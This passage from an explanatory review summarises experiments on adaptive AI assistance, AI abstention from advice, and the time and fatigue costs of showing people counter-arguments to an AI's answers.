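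Buçinca and colleagues then tested the system in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. The AI recommended the worse set of exercises on 28.6% of the questions. In both experiments, people whose help was chosen to improve their accuracy made significantly more correct decisions than people who always received a recommendation and explanation. They also did better than people who always received only an explanation and people who received help at random. According to Harvard's engineering school, people and the AI together often outperformed both people alone and the AI alone.

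The advantage over random help matters most here because it suggests that the system gained from choosing the right moments, not just from varying the help. But none of the four kinds of help argued against the AI's answer, so the experiments support adaptive assistance in general rather than selective devil's advocacy. A developer could add a counter-argument to the list of actions, but would need many past decisions with known right answers to train the system.

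The version that aimed to teach people was less successful. It produced significantly more learning than the accuracy version only among people with a low need for cognition, and only in the first experiment. These people also seldom pressed the button to see the AI's recommendation, while people with a high need for cognition were more than twice as likely to press it. If judges get a challenge only when they ask for one, those who think least about the answer may therefore not get one.

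### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

Withholding some advice can also change how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) report a preregistered experiment with 455 people who made eight decisions on topics such as credit cards, debt and retirement savings. Each decision had two good options and two or three bad ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice, but never learned whether they were right.

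One group received advice on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, but the AI actually showed "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions between the third and the sixth. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, which were the ones that counted.

| | Advice every time | Advice withheld twice |
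|---|---|---|
| Experts' acceptance of advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Non-experts' acceptance of advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Experts' mental burden (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Non-experts' mental burden (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The "experts" were the 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly, and they did not need any qualification. Experts and non-experts responded significantly differently (p = .016), but the fall among non-experts was not significant by itself. An organisation that looked only at the average could miss both effects.

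Wolczynski and colleagues argue that constant advice tires confident people because they have to reconcile each recommendation with their own view. The data partly support this. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, those who always got advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. In the other group, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. The decline under constant advice was not quite significant (p = .082), and mental burden accounted for only an estimated 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference, so something else must explain most of it.

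The comparison group's treatment partly resembled universal challenge because, on two of the middle decisions, the AI told people to choose the other good option even if they had already chosen a good one. These needless corrections might have annoyed the experts, but those who faced more disagreement were no less likely to accept the later advice.

All the AI's advice in the experiment was correct, so accepting more of it could not do harm. With a fallible AI, withholding some advice might also make confident people more willing to accept its mistakes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that how often an AI gives advice affects how people receive it, but it doesn't show that people become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

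### Time, fatigue and habituation

Added time is the easiest drawback to calculate. When people saw a supporting explanation, Srinivasan and Thomason made them wait 15 seconds before deciding. If each counter-argument took as long, 100 of them would add 25 minutes of work, and 1,000 would add just over four hours. Careful checking takes far longer. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers spent 20 minutes per question on research, and at that rate 1,000 answers would take about 333 hours.

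AI assistance that saves time can also cause mistakes. In *Adaptive interventions for both accuracy and time in AI-assisted human decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and Doshi-Velez (2023) observe that some kinds of assistance make people faster but increase overreliance, while others reduce overreliance but slow people down. They propose adapting the assistance to the question and the person. A hurried emergency doctor might reasonably skip reading an objection to a minor recommendation, but not an objection to a dangerous prescription.

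*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to ignore warnings after receiving too many of them. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research on clinical software in which people accepted alerts substantially less often when there were large numbers of them. They also cite a field study of radiologists by Lebovitz and colleagues, in which two of three departments stopped using AI recommendations because they found them too demanding. Both findings come from real workplaces, but they concern alerts and advice. Objections to an AI's answer may be more or less tiring to read.

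*When not to help* (2025) models this problem with simulated users. Before each decision, the AI estimates how well the user would do alone and weighs the benefit of helping against the risk that the user will pay less attention to the AI in future. This strategy did better than always helping or never helping. But simulated users lose interest at whatever rate the researchers choose, so the result can't show how quickly real judges tire of objections.

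None of these experiments measured how people respond to counter-arguments over months of ordinary work. The financial decisions took about 15 minutes, and the 30 problems in the trust experiments took a median of 15 to 20 minutes. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers worked for several weeks, but without counter-arguments.

Practice could make judges better at using objections, as it did for Schweiger and colleagues' managers, but it could also teach them to ignore objections. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the judge sees an objection to every answer, 19 of every 20 objections are to correct answers. A judge who notices this has good reason to stop reading them, and will then miss the one that concerns a real error. With the good flag in the example, 30 of every 100 objections concern a real error, so the judge has more reason to keep reading.
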